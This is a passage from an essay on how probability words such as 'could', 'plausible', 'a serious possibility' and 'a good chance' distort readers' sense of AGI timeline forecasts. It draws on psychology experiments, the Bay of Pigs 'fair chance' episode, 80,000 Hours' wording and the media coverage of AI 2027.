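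The speakers and listeners in that comparison were different people, and the battery times differed slightly, but the gap also appears within the same person. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a distribution of sea-level rises and chose 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, as a "possible" rise. When later asked how likely a 45 cm rise was, the same participants put it at 50%.

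An addition to the 2013 battery task helps explain the choice. Participants could insert "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to" before the number. With "possible", between 72% and 80% of those who inserted one of these chose "up to". They seem to have understood the sentence as a question about the longest the battery could last, which "up to 3.5 hours" answers well. A listener who doesn't supply the missing "up to" instead hears a forecast of 3.5 hours, qualified by a word that usually suggests a middling chance.

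Later experiments tested whether people chose the top value because it was rare. In 2013, Juanchich and colleagues drew new charts for 59 Norwegian students. About half saw charts on which the largest value was the most common one, and between 87% and 93% of that half still called it possible in the battery, diet and jeans tasks. On U-shaped charts, which had peaks at both ends, 90% of the answers went to the top value if it had the higher peak and 54% if it had the lower one. So frequency makes some difference, but people mostly choose the value at the end of the scale. The pattern held even for imaginary objects called Shmulps, which had varying numbers of Glomps, so it can't depend on people caring about the outcome.

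The effect also appears in consequential forecasts. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) ran five experiments with graphs and statements about future warming, sea levels and other climate matters. People used "can" for the highest values regardless of their actual probability, and thought that outcomes that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The results held in Norwegian and English, and for "possible", "could" and "may".

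### Where the effect stops

In these experiments, the researchers chose the probability word. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose their own in 2023, the preference for extreme values largely disappeared. They asked 114 British residents to fill in both blanks in the sentence "It is … that the battery will last for … hours". About a quarter of the completed sentences made no sense and were excluded. Only 15% of the remaining predictions named an extreme value. Most people picked the most common value and described it as "likely", "expected" or similar. Few used "possible".

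The extremity effect therefore depends on which words a prediction uses. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, lists "can", "could", "may", "possible" and "a chance" among the words that lead people to high values, whereas "likely" and "probable" lead them to middle values. Juanchich and colleagues (2013) found in their last experiment that the effect did not carry over to numerical probabilities.

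Even when people chose a central value, they overestimated its chance. The British participants gave their own predictions an average chance of 64%, about twice how often those values occurred on the charts. A later experiment, in which 225 people could choose a range instead of one value, suggests that the error depends on the width of the range. Those who chose only the most common interval overestimated its chance by about 40 percentage points, while those who chose the whole range underestimated its chance by 12 to 14 points. A forecast for a single year is like the narrow interval, so readers who are told that one year is "the most likely" may also overestimate its chance.

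The same paper may help explain why "could" appeals to people who need attention. The researchers gave 93 people three statements about a battery, all presented as correct: that it would last 2.5 hours on average, up to 3.5 hours, or at least 1.5 hours. They also gave them three similar statements about shrinking jeans. People ranked the maximum as the most interesting. They ranked the average as more useful than either the minimum or the maximum, though its advantage over the maximum was clear only for the jeans. Similarly, an early date for AGI may be the part of a forecast that people most want to hear about, though it is probably less useful than the median to someone planning a career.

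### The early tail of a forecast

Unlike a battery, a date has no obvious top score, so if someone says when AGI "could" arrive, the extreme might be the earliest date or the latest. The 2013 experiments included one task of this kind, about how many days a letter takes to get from Norway to the United States. Answers for "possible" did not consistently favour one extreme. On one version of the chart, 47% of answers were the fastest delivery and 40% the slowest, while on the other version 21% were the fastest and 69% the slowest. Juanchich and colleagues suggest this is because people can think of a letter's journey in terms of speed or of delay.

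The purpose of the conversation may determine whether people use "could" for the highest or the lowest value. The 2023 paper describes another study in which participants told someone what a flat could cost to rent. When speaking to a landlord, they gave the highest price the landlord could ask for, but when speaking to someone looking for a home, most gave the lowest. The title of Løhre and Teigen (2014), which begins *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It* and goes on to pair "certainly" with how long the task will take, suggests a similar pattern in estimates of task duration. The 2023 paper counts that study among the replications of the extremity effect.

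Someone who wants to warn people about AI will naturally mention the early end of the forecast, because they are interested in how soon it might come. In the invented forecast, this is the 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and "AGI could arrive by 2028" is a truthful way to report it. A writer arguing against hasty regulation would instead pick the late end and say that AGI could take until the second half of the century.

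Kucharski's average for "could happen" gives a rough idea of what each choice of date would do to readers:

| Sentence | Chance in the forecast | If readers hear 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could arrive by the end of 2028 | 10% | 30 points too high |
| AGI could arrive by the end of 2030 | 30% | 10 points too high |
| AGI could arrive by the end of 2034 | 50% | 10 points too low |

Real readers would not give 40% to every date, because they know that 2034 allows more time than 2028. The table still shows how the two findings combine. The extremity effect leads people to use "could" for outcomes in the tail, which is where the word overstates a forecast most.

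All this extrapolates from experiments about batteries, jeans, diets, post, rents, sea levels and working times, not the arrival of a new technology. Researchers could easily test it by showing people a forecast like the invented one, asking them to complete "AGI could arrive by …", and then asking a second group how likely the speaker thinks arrival by that date is.

### What 80,000 Hours meant by "plausible"

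In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a new strategy centred on AGI. The charity explained that it thought it "plausible" that frontier AI companies would develop AGI by 2030. Its website still had this wording in December 2025. Early in 2026 the charity changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", and the new wording was still there in August.

80,000 Hours acknowledged the change in a footnote. It wrote that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gave no percentages, but said that neither period had a majority of its "credence", or degree of belief.

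Call the charity's probability of AGI by 2030 *a*, its probability for 2030 to 2035 *b*, and its probability that AGI comes later or never *c*. The three add up to 100%. The footnote then supplies two facts:

- *b* is greater than *a*, so *a* must be less than half of what remains once *c* is taken away: *a* < (100 − *c*)/2.
- *b* is less than 50%, so *a* must be more than 50 − *c*, as long as *c* is below 50%.

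The result depends on *c*, which the charity did not disclose:

| AGI after 2035, or never (*c*) | AGI by 2030 (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40–45% |
| 20% | 30–40% |
| 30% | 20–35% |
| 40% | 10–30% |
| 50% | under 25% |

In early 2026, then, "plausible" could have meant a 44% chance of AGI by 2030, with 46% for the next five years and 10% for later. It could also have meant 5%, with 45% for the next five years and 50% for later. Readers can be sure only that the charity thought AGI by 2030 was less likely than not. They can't be sure even of that for 2025, because the footnote describes what the charity believes "now". "Now" suggests that the charity once thought AGI at least as likely to arrive by 2030 as in the five years after.

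Whether the footnote is true under the invented forecast also depends on whether "by 2030" includes 2030. If it means before 2030 begins, the chance is 20% by 2030 and about 32% from 2030 to 2035, so the footnote would be true. If it includes 2030, the chance is 30% by 2030 and about 22% over the following five years, so the footnote would be false.

The decade in the new wording, counted from early 2026, includes both of the charity's periods, so the probability of AGI within it is at least *a* + *b*. Since *b* is greater than *a*, the charity must consider AGI within the decade more than twice as likely as AGI by 2030, yet it calls both plausible. A reader with one fixed number for "plausible" will misjudge at least one of the two claims. Suppose the charity's figures are 20% by 2030 and 30% for the next five years, and readers hear "plausible" as 40%, as they do on average with "could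 happen". They would overestimate the charity's probability by 20 points when reading the old sentence and underestimate it by 10 when reading the new one.

The text around "plausibly" can make AGI seem either less or more likely to readers. The charity describes AGI within the decade as "far from guaranteed", which reminds readers that it might not happen. In the same sentence, it says the view that AGI "could plausibly" arrive in that time is "compelling". The charity is claiming strong support for a weak statement, but someone reading quickly could easily think it finds the case for AGI's arrival compelling.

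### In defence of the word

There are good reasons to use "plausible". It was true under every set of probabilities in the table, at least in the story sense, and people who can see a whole forecast seem to accept this kind of statement. In 2023, Juanchich and colleagues showed 86 people the battery and jeans charts and asked whether it was correct to call the largest value "possible". In the two tasks, 84% and 88% agreed. However, the charts showed them the whole forecast, which readers of a timeline usually don't see.

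Numbers can also mislead. Teigen reviews the argument that a forecast should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it, which psychologists call the *congruence principle*. A forecast of "23% by 2030" would suggest that someone had calculated the date of AGI the way an insurer calculates a death rate, which nobody can do. An organisation's members may also have very different estimates, and a vague word may be the most precise wording they can all agree to.

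A warning also doesn't need a precise probability to be worth giving. 80,000 Hours changed its strategy partly because little work was being done on the risks and because there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are settled. Those reasons could justify the change whether the probability was 10% or 40%. "Plausible" may be enough for a reader deciding whether to take the subject seriously at all.

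Such wording is much less useful to a reader who has to choose between starting a four-year doctorate and looking for a job now, because a 10% chance and a 40% chance could lead to different choices. Writers can tell that reader more without false precision. Teigen points out that a numerical range can be approximate and still protect the speaker's credibility. In its own footnote, the charity uses no numerical probabilities but says that AGI is less likely than not to arrive by 2030, and more likely to arrive in the following five years than before then. Both points would fit in the summary at the top of the page.

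## "A serious chance", "a real possibility" and "a good chance"

Writers who find "possible" too weak often add an adjective to "possibility" or "chance", as in the "serious possibility" that Kent objected to. "Serious" is ambiguous, because it can describe how likely an outcome is or how much it matters.

### Large, or large enough to matter

Few people would call a 10% chance of rain during a picnic "a serious chance", but nearly everyone would use the phrase for a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse this year. The probability is the same, so "serious" must mean something different in each case. For the rain it means "large" (the *size sense*), and for the bridge it means "deserving action" (the *action sense*). A 10% chance is not large, but it is more than enough to justify acting to prevent a collapse.

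"Real" has a similar ambiguity. "A real possibility" can mean a substantial one, or merely one that isn't imaginary and that a sensible person should allow for. "Good" describes only how large the chance is, so people don't say there is "a good chance" of a bridge collapsing when they mean that a 10% risk is worth worrying about.

AGI's arrival would matter a great deal, so a writer can nearly always defend "serious" in the action sense. The invented forecaster from earlier, who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, could honestly call that a serious chance. A reader who reads the word in the size sense and takes it to mean 60% would be 50 percentage points too high, though neither has misused English. One way to find out which sense a writer means is to ask whether they would also call an equal chance of a late train "serious".

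The action sense is an honest use of these phrases, as Ord's volcano example showed. But it can mislead readers who mistake a statement about what deserves action for one about what will probably happen.

### "High enough to act on"

Most writers leave readers to guess which sense they mean, but the 80,000 Hours primer quoted earlier makes its sense clear. It calls the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 "high enough to act on", which compares the probability with a threshold, though it gives a number for neither.

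In the simplest case, acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens and brings a benefit *B* only if it does. Acting on a probability *p* is then worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*.

If the benefit is 20 times the cost, any probability above 5% is high enough to act on. If the benefit is only twice the cost, the probability has to exceed 50%. Readers who don't know what ratio the author has in mind therefore learn very little about *p*.

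The rest of the primer points to a low threshold. It says that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks, which makes one more person's help more valuable, and that five years spent learning about AI "most likely won't set you back", so the downside is small. Someone who believes both could call a 5% chance high enough to act on. The opening claim would be true even at that figure, though the author may well have had a much higher one in mind, since the primer also says that, to a first approximation, either AGI will arrive within five years or progress will slow significantly.

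The threshold also depends on the action. The primer advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field before they apply for jobs, while many people at the start of their careers may need one to three years to build skills. Someone might think a 5% chance justifies the reading but want a 30% chance before abandoning a medical degree. "High enough to justify a few weeks of reading" would be clearer and easier to defend.

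The phrase doesn't state a probability, so it doesn't overstate the author's. Readers can still infer too high a number if they assume that only a large probability could justify a change of career.

### What readers make of the adjectives

Readers disagree widely about what "a real possibility" means. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, surveyed people outside the intelligence and scientific communities. Collins (2018), in *How likely is “likely”?*, a blog post about the results, reports that the middle 90% of answers from the 1,700 respondents ranged from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility", which Collins considers close to meaningless. Women tended to give higher numbers than men, so the average reading of a phrase may depend partly on who is in the audience.

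"A distinct possibility" is no clearer. Good Judgment, a company that trains forecasters, found that people's readings of it ranged from 21% to 84%. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, used the phrase just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Someone who read it as 21% would have prepared very differently from someone who read it as 84%.

People's average interpretation of a probability phrase is steadier than their individual answers. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 studies of what people meant by 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly between studies, even though the groups and the way researchers asked the question differed. This gives some support for using one group's average to estimate another's.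 "Possible" was an exception. It had distinctly different meanings for different people, and adding "serious" or "real" to it may not remove the disagreement.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

These surveys have no writer whose intention researchers could compare with the answers. A famous military misunderstanding does, if later recollections are right.

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a CIA plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018), the chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but told the president only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, later said they had expected people to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought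 it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs.

Some accounts say the author had 25% in mind. Good Judgment gives that figure in retelling the story from *Superforecasting*, a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Tetlock is also one of Friedman's co-authors, so the two figures can't come from rival groups of researchers. The 30% has the clearer source, because Friedman and colleagues cite specific pages of a 1979 book by Peter Wyden. Wyden's book also describes Gray as still troubled by the misunderstanding in 1977. Either way, the number seems to rest on what people remembered years later.

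The memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the defence secretary in February 1961 contains no numerical probability. The plan it evaluated was for a landing near the town of Trinidad, not at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success, but said that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. After that caveat, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The State Department's summary of the documents, *Summary of Print Volume X*, describes even this chance as conditional on significant local support within the first two days.

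Kennedy's optimism may therefore have had causes other than the word "fair". Anyone who remembered the favourable military assessment but forgot that it depended on an uprising would have been too hopeful, even if they understood "fair chance" perfectly. As an invented example, suppose the chiefs meant a 30% chance of success if Cubans rose up, and thought an uprising as likely as not. Assuming the invasion would have failed without an uprising, the overall chance was only about 15%, and forgetting the condition would have doubled the estimate.

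Good Judgment has since tested the phrase at a workshop of financial advisers, political analysts, investors and journalists. After hearing about Kennedy's question, participants put "a fair chance" at anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The median is 30 or 35 points above what the chiefs meant, depending on whether they meant 30% or 25%. Good Judgment has an interest in a striking result because it uses the exercise to persuade people to forecast in numbers, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of audience alone.

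Gray expected readers to discount a polite word as he did, and did not intend to mislead Kennedy. People who write about AI timelines but mostly talk to colleagues can easily make the same mistake when they address the public.

### Superhuman coders as "a serious possibility"

A dispute over *AI 2027* is a rare case where someone used "serious possibility" about an AI timeline and also gave numbers. In 2025 a critic known as titotal published a long critique of the scenario's timelines model. Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, said the critique did not overturn the core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". A superhuman coder is, roughly, an AI that can do an AI company's coding better than its best engineers. Lifland added that the updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders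 by the end of 2027.

The table shows how much the phrase would overstate those figures if readers interpreted it the way respondents in different surveys interpreted the same or similar words.

| Assumed average reading | Basis | Shift if the writer means 25% | Shift if the writer means 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Middle of the Mauboussin range for "real possibility" | 25 points | 10 points |
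| 57% | Average for "realistic possibility" in Kucharski's quiz | 32 points | 17 points |
| 60% | Most common answer for "serious possibility" among Wark's analysts | 35 points | 20 points |
| 70% | Most common answer for "serious possibility" among Wark's policy officers | 45 points | 30 points |

Every row shows an overstatement, but the calculations depend on several assumptions. The first row treats the middle of a range as the average, which is right only if the answers were spread evenly around it. The last two rows use the most common answer as the average. The first two rows also assume that people interpret "serious possibility" as they do "real possibility" or "realistic possibility". Individual readers would still differ widely. The Mauboussin range runs from 20% to 80%, so a reader at the bottom would underestimate a chance the writer meant as 40%, and a reader at the top would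 overestimate one meant as 25% by 55 points.

The weakest assumption is that the models' output matched what Lifland and Kokotajlo believed. Lifland wrote that Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the updated model in depth or worked it into his overall view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, and superhuman coders would presumably come earlier, so his probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 may have been closer to 50%. If so, the first row would show almost no overstatement of his view.

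People who read the whole reply didn't need the surveys, because the percentages were a few paragraphs below the phrase. The calculation applies to anyone who saw the phrase repeated without the percentages.

"Serious" also made the conclusion harder to overturn. The models allowed for AI progress that speeds up by itself, even before AI starts to automate AI research. Lifland accepted that people who were very confident this would not happen should give superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a significantly lower chance, though still above 10%. If the probability fell to just over 10%, the core conclusion would still hold in the action sense of "serious", but not in the size sense. A critic who thought the dispute was about a probability of 25–40% could therefore win the argument about the number without refuting the "serious possibility".

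Lifland said that one reason for not adding a prominent disclaimer that the forecast relied on intuitive estimates was the fear that outsiders would then dismiss it as useless, even though it was informative. Lifland admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. But the worry is reasonable, since a caveat can also leave readers with a lower probability than the writer believes.

### Which way a phrase points

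A writer who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 can call this "a serious chance" or "unlikely". These phrases suggest different numbers and also differ in *directionality*, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or to it not happening. "A small chance" is positive in this sense, and "unlikely" is negative.

Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes introducing the idea in 1987 with two imaginary oil forecasters. One said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds of people thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them thought the forecaster who said "possible" had been more right. By the same logic, if AGI arrives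 early, people may give more credit to a writer who called early arrival "possible" than to one who thought it more probable and called it "not quite certain".

A simple test of a phrase's directionality is to add "because" to a sentence that uses it. The natural way to finish "There is a small chance of AGI by 2030, because …" is with a reason AGI might arrive, such as rapid progress in coding, while the natural way to finish "AGI by 2030 is unlikely, because …" is with an obstacle.

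Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people in the UK, and used a version of this test in some of them. They mostly compared "unlikely" with "a small possibility" or "a small probability". "A small chance" appeared only in supplementary experiments, which had similar results. In one of the main experiments, 481 people answered questions about one of two phrases in statements about the climate:

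| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that none of the models had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers took "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean similar probabilities, with "unlikely" slightly higher. But nearly everyone who read "unlikely" thought about why the event wouldn't happen, while most people who read "a small possibility" thought about why it would. Surveys that collect only percentages, like most of those described so far, can't detect this difference.

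The choice of phrase may affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer-game study in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than players who read that it had "a small probability". Their own results on concern were mixed. In an experiment with 802 people, the wording of a forecast of 3°C of warming made no clear difference to concern. In another, with 873 people, positive wording of a temperature forecast did increase concern. Directionality also had less influence on how much scientific agreement people perceived when a forecast went beyond their own expectations. If the same is true of AI, the choice between "unlikely" and "a small chance" may matter less to readers who find AGI by 2030 hard to believe.

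The choice of direction can also reveal whom a speaker is arguing with. Juanchich and colleagues describe research in which people more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and "a chance" if someone had just estimated 10%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2030 might therefore tell an excited investor that it is unlikely and a dismissive official that there is a real chance. The forecaster would be expressing the same belief to both, phrased to correct each listener's estimate. The readers of a web page hold different views, so a sentence written to rouse sceptics will also reach people who already expect AGI too soon.

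Numbers also direct readers' attention towards or away from an outcome. In the experiment with 802 people, "10–33%" pointed readers towards the warming happening, as "a small probability" did. A charity that wants people to think about an early arrival of AGI can therefore use a percentage instead of "serious".

### Two "good chances"

"A good chance" is another positive phrase, and 80,000 Hours has used it for both shorter and longer timelines. Its primer says there is "a good chance" that by 2028 AI agents will surpass humans at coding and reasoning, have expert-level knowledge in every domain and complete multi-week projects on a computer by themselves. A June 2025 newsletter said there was "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030" (80,000 Hours, 2025).

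Whether both can be true depends on what counts as AGI. The primer says that the agents it describes would satisfy many people's definition. For a reader who accepts such a definition, AGI by 2028 and no AGI by 2030 can't both happen, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%. If "a good chance" means the same probability in both sentences, that probability is at most 50%.

Readers probably infer a higher probability than that. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, an online survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, found a median of 80% for "very good chance", with half the answers between 75% and 90%. "Good chance" without the "very" should be somewhat lower. If it is 70%, a reader who treats the agents as AGI would get probabilities that total 140%, when they can total at most 100%.

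The newsletter defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can "reliably replace humans on a wide range of tasks". Under that definition, the agents could arrive by 2028 without being AGI, and the two sentences would no longer conflict. But two 70% chances must overlap by at least 40 points, so the reader would still have to believe there is at least a 40% chance that AI will outdo humans at coding and reasoning by 2028 and yet be unable to reliably replace them on a wide range of tasks two years later. This view is coherent, and may be what the charity thought, but hardly anyone would work it out from the phrase "a good chance".

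The primer's "good chance" is also conditional. It relies on extrapolating trends that the primer says will continue for four years "absent major disruption", such as a war over Taiwan or a collective decision to slow AI down. A reader who remembers "a good chance by 2028" but forgets these conditions, as may have happened with the Cuban uprising, will think the charity more confident than it was.

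The newsletter is evidence that 80,000 Hours doesn't always choose words that make AGI sound close. Most of it gives reasons to expect a longer wait, including possible shortages of computing power and investment, and the lack of any sign in financial markets that an upheaval is imminent. It also says that AGI could still arrive very soon. Someone who saw only the sentence about 2028 and someone who saw only the sentence about 2030 could still form opposite ideas of what the charity believed, because "a good chance" directs attention to whichever outcome follows it.

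## "Within a few years", "this decade" and named years

To interpret "a serious chance", a reader needs to know both the probability the writer means and the period it covers. A claim about "this decade" covers ten years if it was made in January 2020, but only three or four if it was made in December 2026.

### How the chance depends on the window

The simplest way to compare time windows is to assume that AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive in a given year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it stays away for *t* years in a row is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The chance that it arrives at some point in those *t* years is therefore

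1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

If a writer gives AGI a 30% chance over four years, *h* is about 8.5%. The same yearly chance gives very different totals for other windows:

| Window from December 2026 | Years | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| "This decade", ending with 2029 | 3 | 23% |
| "This decade", ending with 2030 | 4 | 30% |
| By the end of 2033 | 7 | 46% |
| "Within ten years" | 10 | 59% |

Readers who misjudge the period a phrase covers can think AGI is nearer or further away than the writer meant. Suppose the writer means a 30% chance by the end of 2030, but a reader takes "this decade" to mean the next ten years. If the reader spreads the 30% chance evenly over those ten years, they should give only 13% to the first four, so they think AGI is less imminent than the writer does. If instead the writer means 30% over ten years and the reader thinks the decade ends with 2029, the reader will put the chance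 by the end of 2029 at 30%, while the writer would put it at about 10%.

"This decade" also covers less time each year. Someone who has believed since January 2020 that AGI has a steady 8.5% chance of arriving each year would have put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2029 at 59% then, and would put it at 23% now. Someone whose estimate for the decade stayed at 30% would have had to raise their yearly chance from 3.5% to about 11%. When an organisation still says "this decade" after several years, readers can't tell whether it has become more worried or just hasn't updated the page.

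The invented forecast from earlier gave a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, that chance falls to 22%. After another year without AGI, it falls to about 12%. The phrase "a serious chance this decade", left online, would overstate the forecaster's view a little more each year.

The window for "within a few years" starts again each time someone repeats the phrase. There is little evidence on how long readers think that window is. The officials in Wark's 1964 study disagreed about whether "next few years" ended after three, four or five years. If an event has an 8.5% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening is 23% within three years and 36% within five.

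A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance of AGI stays the same can announce a 30% chance of AGI "within four years" every four years without contradicting themselves. If that estimate is right, the chance that three windows in a row pass without AGI is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A forecaster who gave the right odds every time could therefore easily seem to be repeatedly raising false alarms. But the moving window also protects bad forecasters, since there is never a date on which anyone can say they were wrong.

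Two time windows in the same statement can also be hard to reconcile. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95% and the yearly chance is constant, the chance by the end of 2027 is about 77%, which is high for "possibly". The statement is consistent only if Amodei put most of the probability in 2028 to 2030, or used "possibly" for something quite likely.

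Some reports give a timeframe but no probability. According to Fortune, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade. Readers can't tell from this whether Altman thinks it is nearly certain or only more likely than not.

### One forecast over several presidencies

Ord's *Broad Timelines* takes Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts and divides the probability by US presidential term, a period American readers can easily picture. The last column below adds the yearly chance that each share implies, if such AI hasn't arrived before the term begins.

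| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Running total | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 15% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 10% |
| Later terms | 24% | – | – |

The yearly chance rises and then falls, so the constant-chance formula is only a rough guide to what a real forecaster believes.

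In Kokotajlo's forecast, no single presidential term has more than a 50% chance of being when this kind of AI arrives. He could have said that it would most likely arrive under the next president, even though his forecast implied a 65% chance that it wouldn't. Ord warns against planning only for the next term, because people would then be unprepared if it arrived earlier and unable to use the extra time if it arrived later.

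Ord's own forecast is broader still, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. It concerns AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands this kind of forecast and says that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "4 years".

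The width matters to anyone choosing a long project. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years reduces the book's value by only about 20%. Someone told only that AI could transform the world "within a few years" might have decided not to write it. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the book would lose about half its value, a much stronger reason to hesitate.

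### How *AI 2027* got its year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 for about a year when the team began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another contributor, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. When the scenario came out that April, co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year.

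The other authors had later medians but were comfortable with the date. On the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. When the review *Thoughts on AI 2027* suggested that perhaps one contributor expected events to move as fast as they do in the story, a contributor replied that they didn't either, and that their median for AGI was the second half of 2028, although the story was close to their modal timeline.

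The most likely story is normally faster than the forecast. Suppose ten setbacks could each delay AGI, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening. The most likely story is the one with no setbacks, which has a 35% chance. Any story with one particular setback and no others has only about a 4% chance. Yet the chance of at least one setback is 65%. A writer who wants to tell one detailed story therefore has good reason to leave out the setbacks, and will then usually describe a future that arrives sooner than they expect.

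This explains the dates in the story better than it explains the title. The team held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", echoing "What 2026 looks like", a scenario he published in 2021. His third choice was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which he has since said is the only one of his three favourites that would have been better in hindsight. Colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year.

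### From "most likely" to "likely"

Some early coverage kept the uncertainty. On the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo's forecast by saying that some kind of machine god "may" be with us by 2027. The worst misreadings came in January 2026, after the authors published a new forecasting model with later dates.

The Inc. article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. The claim was wrong about the date, the event and his confidence. In the scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the possible endings, and not until 2030.

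eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) made a subtler mistake. It told readers that the authors had predicted the event would "likely occur by 2027", and called that year a "central estimate". Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by its most likely year, whereas the people who took Kucharski's quiz gave "likely" an average of 73%. Dropping the word "most" could therefore add more than 40 points to what a reader hears.

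The *Guardian* was more careful than the authors' complaint about it suggests. Its article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario. But it also said that he had "rolled back" his timeline, and contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. A reader who remembered only the two dates would think that the forecast had slipped by seven years.

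How far it had really slipped depends on which dates are compared:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| The scenario's year and the new model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

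The first three rows compare dates of the same kind. The last row compares a modal year with the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project warned that this date can differ significantly from the median of many runs of the model.

The AI Futures Project published its correction on 27 January. It conceded that the comparison was "tricky" because the authors had not reported their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. Its list of faulty articles included one from the *Washington Post* headlined "The world has a few more years". The headline presented a later median as a guarantee of extra time, although Kokotajlo still gave about a 10% chance that AI would match top experts within a year.

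### Was it fair to name the year?

Defenders of the title *AI 2027* argue that vague forecasts are safer for the forecaster but less useful to everyone else. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. *AI 2027* says that concrete predictions make it possible to see years later who was right. Another defence is that people should hear about a serious danger that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

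Critics of the title *AI 2027* mostly worried about its effect after 2027. One argued that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the public, so a later date would have been startling enough and would have stayed relevant for longer. Another thought the title gained attention in 2025 by sacrificing credibility in 2027, which would hurt people who had been more careful. Ord expects some of this damage, because so many people heard about the scenario and so many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Kokotajlo replied to the second critic that the team would probably have changed the title if the objection had come before the launch. He also said he hadn't expected people to make so much of the difference between the mode and the median, which he had put in the website's first footnote.

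The year in the title of "AI 2027" arguably won't matter much. Few people will complain about it if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if AI isn't, "AI 2029" would not have looked much better.

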